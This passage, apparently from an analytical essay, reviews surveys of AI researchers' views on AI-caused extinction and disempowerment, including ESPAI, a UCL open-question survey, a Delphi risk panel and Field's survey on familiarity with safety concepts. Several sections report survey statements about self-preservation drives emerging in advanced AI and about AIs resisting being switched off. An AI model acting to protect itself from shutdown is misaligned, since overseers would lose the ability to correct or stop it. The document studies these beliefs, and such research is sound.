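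None of these differences would change the headline figure much. But they are differences in background, and two researchers of the same age, sex, country and citation count can disagree completely about extinction. Enthusiasm could also bias the sample as much as worry. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that expert surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve.

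### What prior thought shows

The most direct check on whether worried people were overrepresented is a question about how much respondents had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3% chose "a great deal", the answer for people with a particular interest in the subject. Almost all members of the AI safety community would choose that answer, so they can't make up much more than a tenth of the sample.

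AI Impacts then looked only at people who answered "very little" or "a little", meaning the subject had come up in conversation a few times at most. Their median probability of extinction or severe disempowerment was 5%, the same as for the whole sample. These respondents are unlikely to have taken the survey because they fear AI or to have recognised the names on the invitation, so their answers are good evidence that the 5% median didn't come from people who were already very worried about AI.

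The table in the preprint by Grace and colleagues that conflicts with one of the preprint's own medians also doesn't fit the totals for the whole survey. The table seems to point the other way, with the most engaged respondents accounting for most of the alarm. It lists 71% of the 1,113 respondents who had thought a lot about the subject, and 34% of the 621 who had thought little, as putting the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 10%. Those shares come to about 790 and 210 people, or 1,000 in total. Across the whole survey, only about 1,020 people gave an extremely bad outcome a chance of 10% or more. That leaves around 20 such people among the roughly 970 other respondents, who had mostly thought about the subject a moderate amount. Their rate would be about 2%, compared with 34% among those who had thought less and 71% among those who had thought more.

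The table's figures for extremely good outcomes also conflict with the medians the preprint lists elsewhere. In the table, only 41% of people who had thought a lot gave such an outcome more than a 10% chance, yet their median was 15%. Among people who had thought little, the table's figure is 68%, yet their median was 10%. The direct extinction questions offer a safer comparison, with a median of 9% for people who had thought a lot and 5% for those who had thought little. More thought goes with somewhat higher answers, and the median is still 5% when the people who had thought most are left out.

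These results still cover only people who responded. A researcher who has barely thought about superhuman machines, but is interested enough in AI's future to take a 16-minute survey, may expect bigger effects from AI than a colleague who deletes the email. An earlier survey, cited by Grace and colleagues, gives a reason to take this possibility seriously. In 2019, Baobao Zhang and others surveyed researchers from NeurIPS and ICML, ESPAI's original two conferences, and 524 of 2,652 (20%) responded. The median probability they gave for an extremely bad outcome was 2%, compared with 5% in both the 2016 and 2022 ESPAI rounds.

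A bias large enough to hide a near-zero median seems unlikely, because many separate checks failed to find one. A smaller bias that raised the median from 2% or 3% to 5% would be much harder to detect, and none of the checks rules it out.

### Whether people who write 5% mean 5%

Few people have practice with very small probabilities. Someone who thinks extinction is possible but extremely unlikely may write a small whole number because that seems like the expected way to answer a percentage question.

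An experiment in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), by Ezra Karger and colleagues, shows how much wording could affect survey answers. College graduates estimated existential risks from AI. Some first saw the odds of other rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Grace and colleagues report that answers differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how Karger's team asked. A drop of six full orders of magnitude would turn ESPAI's 5%, or 1 in 20, into 1 in 20 million.

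Grace gives several reasons to doubt that researchers' answers are anywhere near this far off. A person whose real estimate is 0.0001%, and who feels obliged to enter a whole number, would more naturally enter 0 or 1 than 5. Many other respondents answered 10% or 50%, and it would be strange if they also meant tiny chances. She knows of only one observation of the effect, and points out that even if it is real, nobody has shown that the lower answers are more accurate.

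The experiment changed the answer format and the examples at the same time. The "1 in X" format makes it easy to write a tiny probability, which may let respondents express what they already believed. The examples may instead lead respondents to think that a sensible answer is somewhere near 1 in 300,000. An experiment that varied the format and the examples separately could distinguish these effects.

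Unlike college graduates in general, researchers use probabilities at work, which should make them less easily swayed, though how much less is a guess. Another result from Karger's project gives some idea of how people with practice answer. The project's 88 superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting competitions, gave a median probability of 0.38%, or about 1 in 260, that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The AI experts among its 59 domain specialists gave a median of 3%. The superforecasters' median was well below that of ESPAI's respondents, who were answering a broader question, but far above 1 in 20 million.

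Respondents who give a small probability when they mean zero can distort the median much more than the mean. On the main extinction question in 2023, 47% of respondents gave a probability of 10% or more. If everyone else had meant zero, the median would be zero, but the mean would still be above 13%, down from 16.2%. So even if the median is badly inflated, a large minority of researchers still gave the risk a substantial probability.

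Finally, Grace argues that if the effect were real, people who had thought longer about AI risk should give lower answers, because they would have come across other rare events to compare it with. Respondents who had thought more gave higher answers, but this is weak evidence if worry made them think about the subject.

### Extinction and disempowerment in one question

Grace lists this as one of the survey's serious limitations. On the direct questions, respondents give a single number for extinction and severe disempowerment combined. She deliberately made these questions broad because she is interested in any outcome that amounts to the end of humanity's story, including ones with survivors.

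An answer of 5% could therefore mean 4% for extinction and 1% for disempowerment, or the reverse. Grace suspects that extinction often gets the smaller part, because some respondents mentioned other outcomes in written comments and, in her experience, AI researchers more commonly express concern about other things. AI Impacts warns that summarising such answers as "risk of extinction" can mislead, perhaps more than people expect, since extinction and disempowerment may bring quite different causes to mind. Extinction may suggest an engineered virus, while disempowerment may suggest a government or company that gradually hands decisions to machines until it can't take them back.

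The general question doesn't settle the matter. Grace and colleagues note that its median for extremely bad outcomes was close to the medians for the direct questions, and suggest that most of the extremely bad outcomes respondents imagined were extinction or severe disempowerment. They may be right, but we still wouldn't know how many respondents imagined extinction and how many imagined disempowerment. Similar medians are also weak evidence when so many people choose 5% for almost any small risk.

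The answers are still useful despite this objection. The combined figure may be the right one for someone deciding whether to fund research on keeping AI systems under human control, since both outcomes would be permanent. But the data don't support the claim that "the typical researcher sees a 5% chance that AI kills everyone", because the figure for literal extinction must be lower unless respondents assigned zero probability to disempowerment. Asking about each outcome separately would show how much lower.

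### Whether researchers can forecast this at all

The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* makes a more basic objection. As its title suggests, it rejects probability estimates as a guide to which speculative risks deserve attention. It accepts that existential risks are necessarily somewhat speculative, because by the time there is concrete evidence it may be too late to act. But governments don't spend much effort on the risk of an alien invasion, for example, because they have to set priorities.

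ESPAI's own questions about timing give this objection a good deal of support. HLMI requires machines to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts asks a separate group of respondents about "full automation of labor", which sets the same standard for every *occupation*. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation as well. The second date should be about the same as the first, or earlier. The preprint by Grace and colleagues gives these years for a 50% chance of each:

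| Round | Every task (HLMI) | Every occupation (full automation) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the gap can't come from asking different kinds of people. Grace and colleagues say they don't know the cause, but they offer some possibilities. Only the HLMI question tells respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. Respondents may think of occupations as involving more physical work, or may answer about when employers will adopt the machines, although the question asks only about feasibility. Before the full-automation question, respondents also estimate dates for four particular occupations and name one they expect to be among the last to be automated, and thinking about the hardest cases first may make full automation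 seem further off.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* also uses the gap as an example of a framing effect, but it describes HLMI as machines that can do most human professions as well as a typical human. That is Müller and Bostrom's standard, which is easier to meet than ESPAI's. If ESPAI had used it, a long gap would be much less surprising, because machines could do most jobs adequately decades before they could do all of them better than people. The gap is puzzling because ESPAI's two definitions are so close.

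A smaller change in question format also shifts the dates. Half of the respondents name the years by which HLMI will have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half give the probability that it will be feasible within fixed numbers of years. In 2023, the 50% chance was 17 years away with the first method and 34 years away with the second. AI Impacts gives the two methods equal weight because it doesn't know which is more accurate, so the published year of 2047 depends partly on that weighting.

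The extinction answers look steadier by comparison, with medians of 5% or 10% however AI Impacts worded the question in 2023. Grace treats this as evidence that the finding is robust, but the wordings are fairly alike. Each mentions extinction and asks for a percentage, and none makes respondents work through the steps that would have to lead to disaster. The full-automation question includes some preparation of that kind, and its answers came out about seventy years later. If researchers first had to estimate the chance that anyone builds a dangerous system, that safeguards fail and that nobody can reverse the damage, their final answer might be much lower than 5%, or it might be higher if the exercise made the route to disaster more vivid.

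Grace acknowledges that the forecasts are rough but defends them. She argues that a government can't avoid guessing at a technology's dangers when it decides whether to regulate it or hurry it along, and that the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever is in charge. She says the right response to the estimates is often more dedicated analysis, not action based on the exact numbers. Dietterich, who refused to give her an estimate, similarly told Scientific American that most people who answer these surveys aren't doing a careful risk analysis, and that getting useful answers would mean paying researchers to do one.

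## Surveys that let researchers name or rank their own concerns

In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London asked AI researchers an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The question mentioned no particular danger, whereas AI Impacts asks ESPAI respondents to give a probability for extinction. About 3% of the respondents to the UCL survey wrote about existential risk. The team first reported on the survey in *Visions, values, voices* (2025). In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) explain how they sorted the answers, and argue that the 3% figure corrects a public debate in which a few powerful people emphasise extreme promises and threats.

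### What researchers wrote

The open question drew answers from 3,718 people. One team member sorted a tenth of the answers into 65 categories, and the team then revised the list to 51. An answer could go into up to three categories, so the shares add up to more than 100%. The table shows the four largest categories and the four most closely related to extinction.

| Category | What it covers | Share of answers |
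|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Deliberate harm by criminals or members of the public | 10.6% |
| Misuse | Incorrect or inappropriate use | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | False or misleading content | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | AI replacing human workers | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | Keeping AI in line with human values and under human control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | Catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI | 3.4% |
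| Advanced AI | Superintelligent or sentient systems | 2.0% |
| Disempowerment | People losing agency or meaning to automation | 1.0% |

Existential risk ranked sixteenth, with about 126 answers. More respondents were worried about hype, or exaggerated claims about AI, which got 5.1%.

The 3.4% depends partly on where the team drew the lines between categories. The team put one respondent's fear of "Eventual disempowerment of humans" as AI systems become more capable and general under disempowerment, but ESPAI's extinction question would also cover it if the loss of power were severe and permanent. The last four rows of the table add up to 10.4%, which is an upper limit for the four categories together because some answers probably fell into more than one of them and many worries about alignment have nothing to do with extinction. So probably between 3% and 10% of respondents named a danger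 of the kind ESPAI asks about. By comparison, nearly 25% mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use.

Some answers in the malicious use category could also express fears of extinction, since a terrorist with an AI-designed virus would belong there. Probably few do, because the answer that O'Donovan and colleagues print as typical of the category comes from someone who says they aren't worried about a rogue superintelligence, only about what people do with much less intelligent AI.

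O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" and not as a potential superintelligence. But 51% of their respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI, usually understood as AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks) is inevitable, and only 24% disagreed. The questionnaire didn't define AGI, so some of the 51% may have had something modest in mind. Even so, it's hard to say that the group as a whole expects AI to stay ordinary. Among those who thought AGI inevitable, 5% raised existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who didn't, but the great majority still named something else.

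Ananya Karanam, one of the UCL researchers, goes further in an essay about the survey titled *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not*. The open question can't support that conclusion, because someone whose second-greatest worry is extinction would name only their greatest, and their answer would look the same as that of someone who never thinks about extinction.

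### Who answered the UCL survey

There is no complete list of AI researchers, so O'Donovan and colleagues compiled one from arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, often before peer review. Their list had 165,226 people who had posted work in four AI-related subject areas between January 2020 and February 2024, and they invited a random 99,516 of them to take the survey. This population is broader than ESPAI's and includes scientists who use AI tools in other fields and social scientists who study AI, though 75% of respondents said their job mostly involves AI.

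Of the people invited to take the UCL survey, 7,595 started it (7.6%), 5,318 finished it (5.3%), and the team analysed 4,260 of these responses (4.3%). O'Donovan and colleagues give the response rate as 7.6%. AI Impacts gives it as 4%, rounded from 4.3%, and contrasts it with ESPAI's 15%. ESPAI's figure uses a looser standard, since it counts everyone who answered at least one question, but it is also well above the UCL survey's 7.6%.

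AI Impacts also criticises the UCL team for leaving out 20% of completed surveys. O'Donovan and colleagues kept only people who had finished the survey and clicked "yes" on a consent form, so missing consent may explain the exclusions. Exclusions on this scale can be justified. AI Impacts itself dropped 23% of the replies to its 2024 round because it had invited those people by mistake.

Low participation is a more serious problem, since the 3,718 people who answered the open question were under 4% of those invited. UCL sent two reminders but offered no payment, so the respondents are probably unusually interested in AI's effects on society, and O'Donovan and colleagues accept that some self-selection is likely. Whether this raises or lowers the 3% figure is unknown. People who fear extinction may be keener than others to say so, or they may be less likely to answer an academic survey about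 responsibility and public engagement.

### Concern ratings in ESPAI

In one ESPAI question, AI Impacts lists eleven scenarios and asks how much concern each deserves over the next thirty years. Respondents rate each scenario separately, so they can express concern about several instead of naming only their greatest worry.

AI Impacts reported that in 2023 at least a third of respondents thought each of the eleven scenarios deserved substantial or extreme concern. Grace and colleagues found that more than half thought so about six of them. According to the news site DailyAI, the most alarming scenario was the spread of false information through deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio), which worried 86% of respondents.

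The 2024 results follow much the same order. Portfolio reports these shares for substantial or extreme concern:

- AI makes it easy to spread false information, for example deepfakes: 83%
- People use AI to manipulate public opinion on a large scale: 77%
- Dangerous groups get powerful tools such as engineered viruses, authoritarian rulers use AI to control their populations, or AI increases inequality: 69% to 72% each
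- A very powerful AI has badly set goals: 46%
- AI causes a catastrophe: 43%

In a survey that let researchers pick as many concerns as they liked, a little under half picked the ones closest to extinction-risk framing, far fewer than picked deepfakes. Respondents' median estimate of the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment was 10%.

The ratings don't separate how likely a scenario is from how bad it would be. A researcher might rate deepfakes a "substantial" concern because they are common, and give misaligned AI the same rating because it could kill everyone, even if they think that very unlikely. The survey also spreads catastrophic risks over several scenarios. About 70% of respondents were seriously concerned about AI helping dangerous groups make things like engineered viruses, which could in principle cause human extinction. Someone who fears extinction mainly through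 bioterrorism could reasonably give low ratings to both scenarios about the AI itself.

### A panel of risk specialists

In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts to assess 24 risks from AI. Their study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's ratings and reasons, and can then change their own answers.

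The results sound more alarming than ESPAI's. If companies and governments carry on as they are, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. They put the chance at 21.5% for dangerous capabilities, such as deception and weapons design, and 16.6% for competition between developers. Even with reasonable, cost-effective precautions, they put five risks above 10% and all 24 above 5%.

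But the panel was judging a much smaller event than extinction. A catastrophe here means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy. A million deaths is about one person in every 8,000, and a single hurricane can cost more than $100 billion. An expert could, without contradiction, give a 20% chance of such a catastrophe and practically no chance of extinction.

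Saeri and colleagues warn that their scale's thresholds for different kinds of harm may not be equally severe, and that small changes to them could move a risk across the 10% line. GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), a press release for the study, also advises against combining the probabilities into one overall figure, because the categories overlap. For example, an AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon could belong under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

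The panel also comes from a different population than ESPAI's. The press release describes its members as specialists in AI risk assessment, and the trade publication IDM lists policy advisers, technologists and governance specialists alongside AI researchers. Many panelists are also co-authors of the paper. People who study AI risk for a living have probably thought harder about it than the average machine learning researcher, but they may also have chosen the work because they were already worried. The panelists read each other's reasoning between rounds, so their final answers aren't 272 independent opinions.

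In the UCL survey, experts also picked their top three concerns from 24 risks. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, 23.5% power centralisation, 22.1% disinformation and 21.6% dangerous capabilities. Random picks would have given each risk 12.5%, so experts chose the leading one only about twice as often as they would have by chance. With so many risks to choose from, about three quarters of the experts left even the most common choice out of their top three, although they thought most of the risks could plausibly be catastrophic.

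### Pew's experts and the Cybernews poll

The Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 AI experts for a 2025 report. According to Portfolio, 56% of them expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 17% of American adults. O'Donovan and colleagues, comparing several earlier surveys with their own, report that Pew's experts and the public both wanted more regulation. The experts' general optimism can't be taken as a view on extinction, because ESPAI has repeatedly found people who expect a good outcome and still see a real chance of a terrible one.

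Another survey that O'Donovan and colleagues describe found the same mixture. Luye Bao and two co-authors asked 2,352 AI scientists about risks and benefits and grouped them by their answers. The largest group, 40.9% of the scientists, saw both high risks and high benefits, while only 20.6% were simply positive.

The Cybernews poll of 103 researchers, which ran from 1 to 9 October 2026, asked more directly about catastrophe. All had published or contributed to papers on AI or machine learning, including papers without peer review. The timing matters because, according to Portfolio, industry experts had issued warnings almost daily in the preceding weeks. One came from Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic and spoke of fears that humanity could disappear before the end of the decade.

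Most respondents didn't choose loss of control as the main danger. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that 37.9% thought the main danger of the next ten years was malicious use, such as cyberattacks, disinformation and biological weapons. Another 28.2% chose structural effects, such as the concentration of power in a few companies, and alignment problems ranked below both. Yet more than four in ten of the same respondents thought there was at least a 10% chance of a catastrophe caused by AI this century.

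Other answers were just as mixed. Playtech reports that 30.4% of respondents found it very plausible, and 33.3% somewhat plausible, that an AI system able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. But 48.5% expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be fairly good or very good. Nearly 40% wanted development to slow down, and another 15.7% wanted a temporary halt to work on the most powerful models. Sandle (2026) combines these two groups in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* to report that "more than half" favoured slowing or stopping.

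With 103 respondents, chance alone can move a percentage by nine or ten points in either direction. Thirty-nine people chose malicious use and 29 chose structural effects, a gap too small to show that researchers in general would rank them in that order. The poll also had no earlier round, so it can't show whether the September warnings changed anyone's mind. It is useful because Cybernews asked the same people to choose a main danger and to estimate a probability, which makes the difference between the two kinds of answer harder to attribute to different samples.

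### Why 3% and a median of 10% don't contradict each other

UCL's 3% is the share of respondents who wrote about existential risk when asked for their greatest worry, while ESPAI's 10% is a median probability, so the two figures can differ without contradicting each other. Suppose every researcher in a department thinks there is a 10% chance that AI causes human extinction, and is certain that it will fill the internet with false information, because it already has. If they all name false information as their greatest worry, the median probability of extinction is 10% and the share naming extinction is 0%.

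Such a department is still odd. A 10% chance of losing eight billion people amounts, on average, to 800 million deaths, far more than anyone expects from false information. If researchers worried in proportion to expected harm, nearly everyone who gives extinction a 10% chance should name it first.

When people are asked what worries them, they often don't name the risks they consider most likely to kill them. Many adults know that heart disease is one of those risks, but they would probably tell a friend they were worried about money or their children. Extinction may seem just as remote to a researcher who sees students handing in AI-written essays every week. Respondents may also take the question to be about problems they can do something about. A less flattering explanation is that many ESPAI respondents don't really believe their own 10% estimate of extinction risk, and would be startled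 if someone planned around it. The surveys can't show how common each explanation is, and all of them may be partly true.

The table below matches five of ESPAI's 2024 scenarios with the nearest categories in the UCL survey, to check whether the drop from prompted to open answers is specific to extinction.

| Worry | Named in UCL's open question | Substantial or extreme concern in ESPAI |
|---|---|---|
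| False information | 8.8% | 83% |
| Manipulation of people or public opinion | 1.9% | 77% |
| Inequality | 3.8% | 69% to 72% |
| Misaligned or uncontrolled AI | 4.0% | 46% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 3.4% | 43% |

The concerns match only roughly across the two surveys, which reached different people about five months apart. Still, all four were much more common in the prompted survey than in the open one: about 9 times as common for false information, 13 for an AI catastrophe, 18 for inequality and 40 for manipulation. The UCL survey's figures of 3% for existential risk and 4% for inequality therefore shouldn't be read as the share of researchers who care about those issues.

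The order of concerns also differs in the open answers. Manipulation is near the top of ESPAI's list but only about halfway down UCL's, probably because people who fear it tend to write about fake news or criminals instead. The drop for an AI catastrophe is in the middle of the five, so on these figures an open question doesn't reduce reported concern about existential risk by an unusual amount.

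### Whether prompted questions create the concern

O'Donovan and colleagues object that ESPAI's extinction question excludes other ways of thinking about risk. A critic could go further and claim that researchers did not worry about extinction until AI Impacts suggested it in its survey.

The ESPAI respondents who had thought least about smarter-than-human machines still gave a median probability of 5% for extinction or severe disempowerment. Some of them probably made up their estimate on the spot, since the questionnaire's example for the lowest amount of thought was "I can't remember thinking about this."

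The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet ran a smaller poll in which respondents could decline to give an estimate. It asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk that advanced AI will, before 2050, cause human extinction or a comparable permanent loss of control over the future. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that the answers were very divided. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg put the risk between 60% and 80%, others called it low and the evidence very weak, and some said too little is known to make any estimate. In ESPAI, about 95% of respondents gave a number, but some of them would probably have declined to guess if that had seemed acceptable.

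The stronger claim, that asking about extinction risk creates the concern, is much harder to defend. About 126 people in the UCL survey wrote about existential risk although the question didn't suggest it, and up to about 260 more wrote about alignment, advanced AI or disempowerment. AI Impacts can't have prompted these answers unless the respondents had also taken its survey, ESPAI. Prompting also doesn't raise every concern equally. ESPAI asked about all eleven of its scenarios directly, yet 83% of respondents were seriously concerned about false information and 43% about a catastrophe. If mentioning a scenario were enough to create concern, more respondents should have been concerned about one as dramatic as a catastrophe.

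Answers to open questions can also be influenced. The UCL questionnaire also contained a list of possible harms to tick, and respondents most often ticked disinformation, use of data without consent and cybercrime. Those who saw the list before the open question may have had those harms in mind when they wrote. The news has a similar effect. In the summer of 2024, when many countries were holding or approaching elections, worries about fake videos would have come to mind easily.

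Researchers could settle much of this with an experiment that asks a random half of a sample to name their greatest worry before estimating the probability of extinction, and the other half to do so afterwards. If 3% of the first group and 20% of the second named extinction, the probability question would clearly have changed what people were thinking about. ESPAI already does something similar, because half of its respondents rated the everyday risks before any question mentioned extinction and the other half afterwards. Comparing the two halves' ratings of misaligned AI would show whether an early mention of extinction makes people more concerned, provided that AI Impacts assigned the order at random. A difference could still mean only that the question had reminded people of a worry they already had. Researchers would have to ask them again a few weeks later to find out whether it had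 given them a new one.

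## Surveys of familiarity with the risk arguments and agreement with them

A researcher can estimate a 5% chance of extinction without having heard an argument for it. Field designed the 2025 survey of AI experts to find out which ideas about AI risk they know, which objections they accept, and whether the two are related. The respondents who knew least about AI safety were also the least worried. Field suggests that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it, but the survey is too small and too dependent on a few safety researchers to establish that.

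### Who took Field's survey

Field emailed about 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, one of the two conferences ESPAI first recruited from. The rest included about 100 PhD students in machine learning and about 20 of Field's LinkedIn contacts. Roughly 10% of those emailed responded. The safety researchers came mostly from ERA:AI, a fellowship in Cambridge that also funded the survey.

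Although 111 people responded, the comparisons between professions involve far fewer. Field's averages for safety researchers are all multiples of one-seventh, and those for industry are all multiples of one-fourteenth, which suggests that only seven safety researchers and 14 people from industry rated the statements about AI risk. The two groups differ by two points on whether people overstate catastrophic risks. That gap is probably too wide to be chance, but if only seven safety researchers answered, mostly from one fellowship, their ratings tell us little about safety researchers in general.

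### Which concepts respondents knew

Respondents rated their knowledge of four concepts from AI safety and four from machine learning on a five-step scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well". The table shows responses in the top two and bottom two steps for the safety concepts. Everyone else said they knew a little.

| Concept | Meaning | Know it well or a fair amount | Never heard of it or only heard of it |
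|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment problem | Making AI systems pursue what people intend | 47% | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors | 23% | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of systems with different goals to share subgoals such as self-preservation | 21% | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | A proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 8% | 77% |

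Field's abstract mistakenly gives 21% as the share who had "heard of" instrumental convergence, which makes the gap look bigger. That 21% knew the concept at least fairly well. About 16% more knew a little about it, and some of the remaining 63% had heard the name.

The figures show that the vocabulary of AI safety hasn't spread far, but people can know an idea without knowing its technical name. In the same survey, 43% of respondents had at most heard of empirical risk minimisation, which means choosing the model with the smallest average error on its training data. Nearly everyone who trains a model does something of the kind. Instrumental convergence may be similar. Most respondents barely knew the term, yet 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs, which is close to the conclusion of the argument from instrumental incentives.

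### Nine statements and two clusters of opinion

Field transcribed 42 of Vael Gates's interviews with AI researchers and used Claude, a language model, to extract common objections to AI safety. Field then turned the nine leading objections into statements, some favourable to AI safety and some not, for respondents to rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). AGI here means AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

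| Statement, shortened | Agree | Safety researchers' mean | Academics' mean | Industry mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs may have a welfare that we should care about | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
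| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

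Safety researchers and academics differ by only about a third of a point on whether self-preservation drives will emerge, but by more than one and a half points on whether we can always turn off a misbehaving AI. On these figures, the main disagreement is about whether people could still shut down a system that had reason to protect itself. Someone explaining the risk to a sceptical academic might do better to start with that question than with self-preservation drives.

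Field describes two clusters of opinion. People who see "AI as a controllable tool" believe that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can switch them off, and that the risks are overstated. They also tend to want AGI sooner and to know less about AI safety. Respondents who wanted AGI soon gave the statement about switching AIs off an average rating of 3.4, compared with 1.8 among those who never wanted AGI built. People who see "AI as an uncontrollable agent" believe that self-preservation drives will emerge and that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

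These are clusters of beliefs, not of people. Field linked two beliefs whenever the correlation between them was at least 0.25, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. At 0.25, answers to one question account for only about 6% of the variation in answers to the other. At least a fifth of respondents called catastrophic risks overstated but still wanted researchers to be concerned about them, so they held beliefs from both clusters.

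### Whether familiarity makes researchers worried

Of the respondents who knew the term "scalable oversight" at least fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the others. Of those who knew the term "instrumental convergence", 29% thought that future AIs will be mere tools, compared with 41% of those who didn't. The correlation between knowing the latter term and thinking catastrophic risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion.

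Safety researchers could account for a good part of the difference between 15% and 41%. The 15% is three or four people out of 20 to 26, depending on how many answered both questions. None of the seven safety researchers can have agreed with the off-switch statement, because a single "agree" would have pushed their average above 1.29. If all seven knew the term, leaving them out raises the share from 15% to between 21% and 23%. That is still well below 41%, but with only 13 to 19 people left, the remaining difference could easily be due to chance.

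Even a solid correlation between knowing the arguments and worrying about the risk would not show what causes it. Learning the arguments might make people worried. For example, a researcher who assumes that someone can always shut a system down may reconsider after reading why the system might try to prevent it. But people who are already worried also look for things to read about the risk, and learn the terms that way. Or a student might pick up both the terms and the worry from colleagues in a lab where everyone talks about AI risk. The same problem applies to ESPAI's finding that respondents who had thought more about smarter-than-human machines gave higher extinction probabilities.

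Selective participation could also make the link between knowledge of the arguments and concern look stronger than it is. A researcher who knows the arguments and thinks they are silly has little reason to spend 15 minutes on a survey about them. If most such researchers ignored Field's email, the survey would underrepresent well-informed sceptics.

Field also found that the most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with machine learning concepts. Field attributes this to concerned respondents focusing more on future systems than on the failures of existing ones, which seems reasonable. A sceptic could instead argue that people worry about AI because they don't understand machine learning well enough. Anyone who rejects that inference should be just as cautious about the claim that people dismiss the risk because they haven't read enough about alignment.

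Opinions can vary widely among well-read people, as a survey of a very different group shows. In February 2026, the organisers of a summit on existential risk asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The 59 who agreed to share their answers gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. These figures aren't directly comparable with ESPAI's medians of 5% and 10%, because the summit question covered every cause, not just AI, and stopped at 2100. More importantly, the attendees were leaders and prominent thinkers in the existential-risk and AI safety communities, and people who choose to work on a danger don't usually consider it negligible.

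The lowest answer at the summit was 5%, the same as ESPAI's median in 2023, and the highest was 95%. Nearly all of the respondents presumably know every safety concept on Field's list, so knowing the arguments can't explain why their answers differ so much.

### An experiment within the survey

Field's survey included a small experiment on whether reading about AI risk changes opinions. Respondents rated the nine statements, read a short passage that the software picked at random, and rated the statements again. The passage came from one of four texts:

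- Stuart Russell's *Of myths and moonshine*, the source of ESPAI's alignment question
- Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, a warning that concentrates on other technologies
- Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which describes a vivid near-future scenario
- a WIRED news article about preventing malicious use of AI, which mentions neither AGI nor existential risk and served as the comparison

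Respondents liked Russell's passage best. They leaned slightly further towards concern after reading, but Field found no statistically significant effect. The emotional scenario and the news article produced much the same response, which Field takes as support for the idea that people hold stable worldviews that are hard to change.

A simpler explanation is that the experiment was too small. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each text. Answers to most statements varied so much that a group's average would probably have had to move by half a point or more for Field to detect the change reliably. Few people change their minds that much in five minutes, especially when they have just written down their opinion. The result counts against a large immediate effect from a short text, but it has little bearing on the possible effect of months of reading.

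A better experiment would recruit several hundred machine learning researchers without telling them the subject, and record how much they know and how worried they are. Half of them, picked at random, would take a paid course of several weeks on the arguments for AI risk and the best replies to them. The other half would take an equally long course on an unrelated topic. Because assignment is random, the two groups should start out with similar worries and similar friends, so a difference in concern six months later would be good evidence that the course caused it. Detecting a difference of 0.3 points on Field's scale would require about 250 people in each group, or fewer if the analysis compared each person's answers with their earlier ones.

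Such a study could also separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of social contact. Some people on the risk course could read alone while others met weekly with someone who works on AI safety. If only the second group became more worried, the social setting would explain much of the increase. It is harder to test whether worry leads people to read, since nobody can assign worry at random. The best option is probably to follow the same researchers for several years and see whether the worry or the reading usually comes first.

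### An important problem, but not a more valuable one to work on

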